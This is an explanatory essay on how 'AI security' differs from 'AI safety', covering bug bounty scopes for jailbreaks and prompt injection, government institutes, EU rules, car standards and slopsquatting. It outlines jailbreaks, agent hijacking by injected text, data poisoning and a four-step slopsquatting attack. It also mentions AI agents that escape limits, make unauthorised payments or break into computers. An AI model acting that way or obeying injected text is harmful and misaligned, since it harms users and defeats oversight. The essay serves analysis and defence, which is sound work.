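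Microsoft has had a guide to sorting reports about machine learning since at least 2019 (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). It covered only deliberate attacks. The entry closest to a jailbreak was the use of a specially crafted query to turn a system to a task its creator had not intended, such as making a face recognition service part of a deepfake generator. Marshall and colleagues called this an abuse case, for which the response was to take down the account. In August 2023, Microsoft added AI categories to its general severity ratings, including one for manipulating a model's responses (Microsoft, 2023).

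Microsoft now treats security effects and harmful content separately. It rates a prompt injection "Critical" if an attacker can take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. The rating is "Important" if the user has to click on something first. Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. Its listed concerns include content on the harmful use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, if the information is not readily available to the public. Microsoft also does not treat extracting a service's standing instructions as a vulnerability, although NIST classifies it as an attack on privacy.

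Google moved its AI products from its abuse bounty programme to a dedicated one in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues are out of scope. Google says a reward programme is not the right format for content problems, but it pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of its main products. An instruction hidden in an email should therefore qualify if it has that effect, even though prompt injections are excluded.

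Google had explained its reasons in 2024 in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. It said that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a bug. A model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks. Google added that jailbreaks have real negative effects and that researchers kept asking it to include them.

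OpenAI divides reports among several programmes. The earlier rules for its security bounty excluded jailbreaks because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In March 2026, it opened a separate safety bounty for risks that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). That programme also excludes jailbreaks, but it accepts attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. These attacks, called indirect prompt injection, have a clear attacker and victim, yet OpenAI lists them under safety. Its two teams may pass reports to each other, so the label probably matters less than it seems.

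OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks. It has run private bounty campaigns on particular harms, and in July 2026 it made the one on biological risks permanent. That campaign pays up to $50,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, one that consistently defeats the model's biological safeguards, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*.

Anthropic's public security bounty covers only weaknesses in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks people to report them to a separate email address. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Researchers who are accepted into the program receive a set of harmful biological questions. They must find one technique that gets detailed answers across a wide range of questions, and the reward depends on how detailed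 and accurate the answers are.

| Company | What it accepts as a security bug | Where it sends the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Google, according to SecurityWeek | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive data, extract model parameters or persistently deny service | Reporting tools inside each product |
| Microsoft | Attacks with a security impact, such as taking another user's data, with a severity rating | A review of content issues as in or out of scope, without a severity rating |
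| OpenAI | Weaknesses in its software, including access beyond a user's permissions | A safety bounty for hijacked agents and other abuse; separate campaigns for some jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Weaknesses in its infrastructure and code | An email address for safety issues; a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks on biological threats |

The four companies broadly agree that a jailbreak which produces only bad content does not belong in the ordinary security process. Other organisations disagree. For example, 0DIN, a bounty scheme for generative AI, counts overriding a model's safety mechanisms as prompt injection, which it rates from low to high severity.

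A bounty's exclusions are also poor evidence of what a company considers a security problem. Anthropic's security bounty excludes physical break-ins, phishing, insiders and denial-of-service attacks, all of which are security problems. Companies exclude problems because testing them would be disruptive, reports would be hard to judge, or another team handles them.

The lack of a complete fix can't distinguish jailbreaks from security bugs either. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, yet Microsoft rates some cases of it as critical. The biological bounties also address most of Google's practical objections. Anthropic uses fixed questions and grading, which make the results comparable, and it pays for universal jailbreaks, so it doesn't have to reward every new wording.

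Companies that put jailbreaks in a separate programme still take them seriously. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a universal biological jailbreak falls between the $30,000 base reward that an ordinary critical vulnerability in its core products can earn and the $100,000 for an exceptional one, going by the figures in Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Anthropic has even described jailbreaks in security terms. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* defines a universal jailbreak as "a vulnerability" that consistently bypasses its model's safety measures.

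Google's point about the user's own session remains. If a hijacked assistant leaks a patient's record, investigators can identify the victim and the loss. When the locum gets her instructions, there may never be a victim, and any victim would be outside the system.

### The locum's case, argued both ways

People who see a security failure can argue that the supplier built its safeguard to withstand people like the locum, and she found a way round it. Cybersecurity has always covered authorised users who go too far. If she had guessed an administrator's password to read her colleagues' salaries, having her own account would not have made that acceptable. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also describes security as preventing unauthorised use as well as unauthorised access, and the locum had permission to use the assistant but not for this purpose. The cause test also supports this view,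 because she meant to do harm.

The surgery wants to protect the salary file, though, whereas the refusal to give poisoning instructions was there to protect other people. If the supplier had never trained the assistant to refuse, the locum would have received the same answer the first time she asked, and her relative would be in the same danger even though nobody had circumvented anything. People who see a jailbreak as a safety failure can reasonably conclude that the harm lies in what the assistant can explain and to whom. The direction test supports them, since the harm passes from the system to somebody outside it.

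Conversely, if the locum had used the same trick to get a limerick, the safeguard would have failed in exactly the same way, but hardly anyone would have minded.

These variations suggest treating the bypass and the harm separately, much as Qi and colleagues did with the poisoned patient. The bypass is a security failure, because the safeguard is part of the AI system and a determined person defeated it. The danger to the relative is a safety matter. This distinction works well for a service that the supplier runs and can defend, but much less well for a model with public weights, which may have no safeguard left to defend. It also lets AI security include jailbreaks without including every dangerous answer.

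Knowing that a bypass is possible is not enough to judge how dangerous it is. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter cited national security without giving details, and that the government apparently believed it knew of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic had watched a demonstration and said that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

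Anthropic said that testers had found no universal jailbreak, but that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any company at present. The dispute was mostly about the harm, and the government was concerned with AI security in the national-security sense. It was also debatable whether the safeguards had been bypassed at all. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that, according to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the bugs. Programmers make the same request every day, and it counts as a jailbreak only if Anthropic had meant to block it.

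## Does AI security include harm done with AI?

Officials in several countries also use "AI security" in a national-security sense, to mean protecting a country and its people from serious harm that AI could cause or help to cause. This includes harm people might do with a model. The US government was worried about such harm when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5, although nobody had broken into Anthropic's servers or tampered with the training data.

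"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems or protecting people from harm done with AI. English allows both meanings, since home security protects homes and fire safety protects people from fire. The terms security engineers use, "asset", "adversary" and "vulnerability", make the difference easier to see.

| | Cybersecurity sense | National-security sense |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The AI system, its model and its data | The country and the people in it |
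| Adversary | Somebody who attacks the AI system | Usually somebody who uses an AI system to attack something else |
| Vulnerability | A weakness in the AI system | A weakness anywhere, such as old software in a hospital |
| Example | A letter with hidden instructions makes the surgery's assistant leak a patient's record | A criminal uses a model to find a flaw in the surgery's booking software, and steals the records that way |

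Someone intends harm in both examples, so both are security problems under the cause test. Under the direction test, the second is a safety problem, because the harm passes from the AI system to its surroundings.

### Two British announcements in a fortnight

The British government adopted both meanings within two weeks. On 31 January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the Code of Practice, which treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. The consultation that preceded it had excluded cyber risks stemming from AI. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the department's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

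The institute tests leading models and studies the risks they pose. In the UK government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers listed the dangers that the new name should reflect. People might use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The team's subjects would include the use of AI to make images of child abuse.

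Those images show that a model can be very secure in the Code's sense and still be a serious danger in the institute's sense. An offender may use a model that somebody has adapted for the purpose, which has no safeguard to bypass. Nobody attacks the model, and good cybersecurity would only help its owner keep it hidden and working.

The two announcements are consistent as policy. The press release describes the National Cyber Security Centre as the national authority on cybersecurity, "including AI", and the institute was to draw on the centre's expertise. The government had one body for protecting AI systems and another for studying the dangers they pose, but it now called the work of both "AI security".

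### The minister's reasons

Kyle (2025) explained the name change in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that the new name better described the institute's focus and matched what the public expected of it. He added that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that Britain could not enjoy the benefits of AI without reducing the risks. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

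The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said his department dealt with those subjects in other ways, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new methods of reducing bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that people adopt AI safely and responsibly.

Kyle was less clear about how much had changed. He said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) described its priorities as the ones the team had always had. But according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute in 2023, had promised that it would explore every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.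 Both men could be right if the team had never spent much time on bias. Even so, Kyle had removed a subject that the government had publicly given to the institute.

### Bias, malfunction and military use

Several critics objected to that removal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told reporters that a range of harms might now go unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact feared that the government would leave decisions about training data to the most powerful internet platforms.

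Birtwistle also said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Kyle partly answered him ten days later in his letter, which named the other programmes. But supporting new methods of reducing bias is different from testing leading models for it before release. The institute was unusually well placed to do that testing because developers gave it early access.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was less interested in bias. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, argued that the new remit covered only harms with a clear perpetrator and would miss an AI system that malfunctioned while running an electricity grid or a water supply. The group compared this to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. It didn't object to the name, and thought American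 policymakers could copy it as long as their own institute kept working on technical failures as well as misuse.

That was a fair reading of the press release, in which every example involved a criminal or a hostile state, but it was less accurate about Kyle's whole position. His letter cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that some risks would come "from the models themselves". He told Parliament that the institute would be critical to dealing with those risks.

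Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, raised a third objection. The renamed institute was to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. Khlaaf took this as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence. Advanced AI models have weaknesses of their own, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them, so relying on them could make the country less secure. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear the models for use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluators, insulated from partnerships with industry.

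Khlaaf uses the first meaning of AI security to argue against the second. A government that sees AI mainly as a weapon others could use may pay too little attention to how easily they could attack its own AI. Her fear about military approval went beyond what ministers had announced, because they had said only that the institute and the laboratory would assess risks together. Her point about independence was better supported, because the government used the same press release to announce an economic partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

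Security specialists were also using the older meaning. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, published the same month, experts took AI security to mean protecting models from hacks, data breaches and poisoning, and disagreed only about what counted as safety. Axios called this view of security universal, although the British government had just given the term another meaning. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, doubted that anyone could neatly sort problems into bias and content. He also worried that people would come to see AI safety as censorship, when it includes work such as keeping nuclear secrets out of models.

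### What the British institute does now

The AI Security Institute's work is broader than its name suggests. Its research areas include cyber misuse and the strength of safeguards, which fits Kyle's description. They also include *alignment*, meaning how reliably AI systems behave as intended, and *control*, meaning how people can oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned. Under *autonomy*, the institute studies whether a system could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. None of these three problems requires a human perpetrator, so the institute's research does not have the gap that the Center for AI Policy feared. Bias is not among the research areas, as Birtwistle expected.

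The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page describes the mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", and mentions security only in the institute's name. The institute no longer belongs to the department that published the Code. In July 2026 the government decided to move the institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, according to that ministry's *Machinery of Government changes*.

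The institute's remit grew again in the autumn. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that it would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department on ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, he also promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. The government had excluded dangers from AI from its 2025 cybersecurity code, and the amendment would bring some of them into law. Later that month the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute gives its earlier funding as £66 million a year.

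Developers provide access to their models voluntarily, so more money doesn't guarantee it. Even a close ally can have trouble examining a model once governments treat it as a national-security matter. In September the institute wrote that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. In October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

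Other countries still call much the same work "AI safety". In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* presents as cooperation on AI security. The partners are the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and their original 2024 agreement was on the "Science of AI Safety". They share information about the risks of advanced AI and ways to test it.

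### The American centre

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that contains neither "safety" nor "security". In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, then said that CAISI would make sure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the body's main role was more or less the same as before.

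The centre has since changed its name again, because a 2026 executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its tasks, on the page NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost word for word those of June 2025, and they mix the two meanings of AI security:

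- The centre helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems. This is the cybersecurity sense.
- It tests whether models have capabilities that threaten national security, especially in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. This is the national-security sense.
- It looks for vulnerabilities, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in the AI systems of adversaries. This involves both, since a foreign model with a backdoor would compromise every American hospital that installed it, and enough compromised hospitals would be a danger to the country.

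The centre's remaining tasks have less to do with either. It compares American and foreign systems, coordinates with other agencies, and represents American interests abroad, which includes resisting foreign regulation that it considers unnecessary. In a presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed the spread of American AI and competition with China among the centre's priorities, along with protecting American AI from adversaries, where AI is again the asset to be protected, in this case as a national asset.

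The centre also has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it.

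Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating the safety of models as a national-security matter that needs discretion and secrecy. He thought this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. British critics had made a similar complaint about bias. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the tests run on models.

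### Separate safeguards for behaviour and weights

The EU AI Act avoids some of the confusion by specifying what each duty protects. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to test those models, reduce the systemic risks they pose and report serious incidents. It separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duty deals with dangers to the model, while the other duties deal mainly with dangers from it.

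The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps providers comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter has one commitment on *safety mitigations* and another on *security mitigations*. Safety mitigations include filtering the training data, teaching a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, and giving users access in stages. Security mitigations guard against unauthorised access to the model and theft of its weights. Each company states which kinds of attacker it intends to keep out.

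For the prescribing assistant, refusing to explain how to poison someone would be a safety mitigation, and the controls on the server that holds the weights would be a security mitigation. A poisoner and someone stealing the weights may both be malicious, so the division doesn't follow the cause test. The risks that companies must consider include cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so the EU's division also counts as safety some work that the British institute calls security, such as training a model not to help with nerve agents.

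The developer's safety mitigations last only as long as its security does, because someone who steals the model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Under the code, a company may stop guarding the weights once it has published them, and it need not start if anyone can already download a more capable model.

Some developers had already made the same division. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 separated *deployment mitigations*, which limit what users can do with dangerous capabilities, from *security mitigations*, which protect the model's weights from theft. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a deployment standard aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a security standard to make the weights harder to steal. "Deployment" is probably a better word than "safety" because it doesn't suggest that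 the harm is accidental.

American agencies draw a similarly plain distinction for incidents. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued joint guidance on AI agents that escape their limits, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. A footnote explains that an AI system is the *source* of what they call a control incident, whereas a system or information is the *target* of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without instructions. An unauthorised payment by an agent, however, may be a control incident but not a cybersecurity incident.

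### Claude Mythos Preview

A single model can be both a source of danger and a target. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Those organisations were to use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

Suppose the surgery's booking software contains a serious flaw that nobody has noticed. A criminal with access to Mythos Preview could ask it to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. The model would be working as built, and the records would leak even if the surgery used no AI. Defending against such an attack is AI security in the national-security sense. NIST's guide for security teams calls resisting attackers who use AI *Thwart*.

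If the company that makes the booking software had access first, it could ask the same question, fix the flaw and send out an update before the criminal could attack. The restricted release was meant to give defenders this head start, which helps only if they find the important flaws in time and users install the updates. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It couldn't tell how much the model had improved at finding flaws in practice. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them, so the evidence that the model helps attackers was stronger than the evidence that it helps defenders.

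The model was also worth stealing. Protecting its weights is AI security in the cybersecurity sense, and here it served national security as well.

On 2 June Anthropic widened access from roughly 50 to 200 organisations, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Each new member could fix more software, but also gave attackers another set of accounts to break into. If every organisation had an independent 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 39% with 50 members (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87% with 200. The real odds are unknown. A stolen account is less serious than stolen weights because Anthropic can shut the account down.

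The same day, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a role in such choices. Mondaq reports that the order asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would submit models for evaluation. If a model's cyber capabilities passed a threshold set by officials through a classified process, the government would get access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had reportedly set the period at 90 days. Developers could also work with the government to choose those partners, but the order gave no criteria for choosing them. A hospital software company that was not chosen would have to wait for access, even if its products urgently needed checking.

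Under the European code, limiting access to vetted users and restricting a model's answers both count as safety mitigations. Anthropic relied more on restricting answers when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

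## Where do failures without a human attacker belong?

A thief who copies a model's weights and a criminal who uses a model to break into a surgery are both adversaries, but many failures of AI systems involve no human attacker. A model may make mistakes, become less reliable as the world changes, or treat some patients worse than others because of what it learned from its training data. It may also pursue a goal that neither its developer nor its user intended, which researchers call misaligned behaviour.

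Under the cause test, mistakes, unreliability and bias belong to safety because nobody meant to do harm. Misaligned behaviour is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether a model can have intentions. Security specialists deal with all of these problems anyway, because they often cannot tell at first whether an attacker caused a failure, and because attackers can exploit mistakes that nobody planted.

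### Snow and stickers

Suppose the vision model in a car mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign because snow covers part of it. In summer, somebody puts white stickers on the same part of the sign to make cars misread it. The camera records almost the same picture, and the model makes the same mistake.

An engineer might say in both cases that the model lacks robustness, but the word has two meanings. One is the ability to keep working when conditions change by themselves. The other is the ability to keep working when an attacker chooses the conditions. As in the formula for evasion, *f* is the model, *x* the original picture, *y* its correct label and *δ* the change. For snow, the engineer wants a low probability of error,

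P(*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*), where *δ* is a change that weather or wear produces at random

For stickers, the engineer wants the right answer every time:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every *δ* that an attacker could produce

If the sign were divided into 100 squares, there would be 3,921,225 ways to cover four of them. Suppose 40 of those ways make the model misread the sign. If snow covered four squares at random, the model would misread about one sign in 98,000. An attacker with four stickers who knew one of the 40 arrangements could make it misread the sign every time. Real snow falls in patches, so the real odds would be different, but a good record in winter would still be little evidence of how the model would handle stickers.

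A defence's failure against attackers is also weak evidence that it will fail in bad weather. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study of image classifiers by Hendrycks and Dietterich, which found that a defence could make a model much more robust to ordinary image corruption even though attackers had already bypassed it. A carmaker that removed such a defence because it failed against stickers placed on road signs might make its cars worse at reading signs in snow.

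American research funding has followed the same division. Qi and colleagues note that a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while a programme at the defence research agency DARPA funded that research. The EU AI Act also separates the two, whereas ETSI covers attacks and unexpected inputs in one provision.

Some cases are hard to classify as either accidents or attacks. A teenager who covers a road sign with stickers of a favourite band acts deliberately but isn't trying to deceive a car. If intention refers to the outcome, as Karanikas proposes, a resulting crash is an accident. Qi and colleagues see a similar grey area when people give AI systems hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement.

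### Drift and poisoning

Investigators can at least photograph and examine a single sign that a model misread. The causes of failure are harder to separate when a model gets worse gradually, especially if it keeps learning from new data.

Suppose the surgery uses a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and retrains it every week on the latest bookings. The program is usually wrong about 8 bookings in 100, and an alarm goes off at 12. One month the figure reaches 15. The cause could be data drift, for example because a bus route has closed and patients who used to keep their appointments can no longer get there. It could also be data poisoning, for example by a former employee with a grudge who is making bookings under false names and not turning up.

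Drift detectors generally compare incoming data with older data and raise an alarm when the difference passes a threshold, according to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020). The alarm doesn't identify the cause of the change, and the right response depends on that cause. The program should learn from the new bookings as soon as possible if the bus route has closed, but not if the bookings are false, because the attack succeeds when the program learns from them.

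Both explanations can be true at once. An attacker can add poisoned data during genuine drift and choose data that contradict the real change. If the false bookings began in the month the bus route closed, the staff might learn of the closure and stop looking.

Checking the data by hand helps, but people have limited time, so many systems have confirmed answers for only some of their cases. An attacker can waste those checks on misleading cases. The surgery would do better to look first at where the bookings came from, since a hundred new patients with the same telephone number are more informative than the error rate. Until somebody does this, the surgery knows that it has a problem but not whether the cause test would class it as safety or security.

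### How carmakers divide the work

The car industry has separate standards for different causes of harm, so an engineer does not have to decide whether "security" includes snow.

ISO 26262, the main standard for *functional safety*, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often a car is exposed to the situation, and how easily somebody can control it. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are. A camera that fails and sends a corrupted picture falls under this standard.

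A system may misread a snow-covered sign even when its camera and computer work exactly as their makers intended. ISO 21448 covers *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, which concerns hazards from the limitations of a system that isn't broken. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of an object detector that misclassifies an object. The standard sorts situations into four groups by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. A snow-covered sign might start out unknown and unsafe. A winter test would make it known, and the engineers could then work on the problem.

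ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. A driver who reads a newspaper because the car seems to steer well enough is misusing it deliberately, but does not want to crash. In AI policy, by contrast, "misuse" usually refers to somebody who wants to cause harm.

According to *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019), deliberate harm to the vehicle falls under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard as covering threat analysis, security goals and verification over the vehicle's whole life. The stickers seem to fall under it.

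The newest of the four, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a car that use AI and does not add another kind of cause. Different parts of one system can fall under different standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that the model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while an ordinary program that prepares data for the model stays under ISO 26262. Its example, a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery, needed only those two standards because it has no complex sensors that snow or glare could interfere with.

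| Why the car misreads the sign | Main standard |
|---|---|
| A fault in the camera's electronics corrupts the picture | ISO 26262, functional safety |
| Snow covers part of the sign and the model cannot cope | ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality, with ISO/PAS 8800 for the model |
| Somebody arranges stickers to deceive the model | ISO/SAE 21434, cybersecurity |

Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive safety requirements partly from a definition of the inputs the model should handle and partly from weaknesses that appear on the road, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes. If the definition includes snow-covered signs, someone has to show that the model can read them.

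This division is harder to keep in practice because one model has to cope with all these causes. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) argues that safety and security are more closely linked for AI because an AI system processes whatever its surroundings present to it. Engineers who retrain a model to read snowy signs may also change how it responds to stickers, so the safety and security teams both need to test it again.

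### Invented software packages

Attackers can sometimes exploit mistakes they didn't cause. Programmers build much of their software from *packages*, ready-made code that they download from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation just fails, and the programmer has to find another package.

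An attacker can turn it into something worse:

1. The attacker asks a popular model a large number of programming questions and notes which package names it invents.
2. The attacker registers one of those names and uploads a malicious package.
3. A programmer somewhere else asks a similar question, and the model recommends the same name.
4. The programmer installs the package, and the malicious code runs.

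Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word *slopsquatting* for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attacker does not have to tamper with the model or contact the programmer.

Checking that a package exists before installing it is no use as a precaution once an attacker has registered the name, as Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) point out in *We Have a Package for You!*. The check has the same weakness as the checksum Alice attached to her payment, which caught random noise but not Eve's tampering.

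Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models make this mistake. They took some prompts from programmers' questions on Stack Overflow and generated others from descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names in all.

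Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist at the time. Earlier versions of the study gave higher rates, which fell by about a fifth when Churilov checked the names against the live registries in November. The best model in the 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%, so the leading models had hardly improved. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with public weights, had a rate of 4.8%, so it no longer lagged far behind commercial models as open-source ones had in 2024.

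Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented about 25% of the Python packages they recommended. Giving the models relevant information before they answered reduced the share to 11.5%, the lowest of any defence tested.

Attackers need package names that models invent repeatedly. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, so a single malicious package could reach customers of several companies if the registry allowed its name. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale would cost about $1,160.

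Few people seem to have taken the opportunity so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in the registries within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some to keep attackers from using them. Churilov had also published the list of shared names by accident, which allowed a comparison with names that had stayed private. About 1% of the names in each group were registered, although the comparison could have detected only a large difference. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had since removed.

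The invented name starts as an error that no adversary induced, and NIST's taxonomy leaves out such errors. It becomes a vulnerability because a stranger can predict it and profit from it. By contrast, if the surgery's assistant invents a drug interaction, a patient may suffer, but it is hard to see how a stranger could profit.

Even then, slopsquatting does not obviously count as AI security in the cybersecurity sense. The attacker's target is the programmer's computer, and the AI system is only the source of the bad advice. The case is clearer if the model is an agent that installs packages on the computer it runs on, because the malicious code then compromises the AI system too.

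### Misinformation on a security list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes ranked lists of security risks that many software developers use. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models ranks misinformation ninth. The entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, calls it a "core vulnerability" and describes two "attack scenarios". The first is slopsquatting. In the second, a company offers a medical chatbot that is not accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP calls this an attack scenario even though it acknowledges that no malicious attacker is needed.

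Bias appears in two places on OWASP's list. Suppose the surgery's assistant recommends weaker painkillers for women because the doctors whose notes it learned from did the same. OWASP names bias in training data as one cause of misinformation. If somebody had manipulated the notes to produce the same bias, the women would get the same poor advice, but OWASP would call it data poisoning and an investigator would look for a culprit. OWASP counts both as security risks, but Qi and colleagues count models that perpetuate bias as a safety concern, and Singapore's guidelines exclude fairness.

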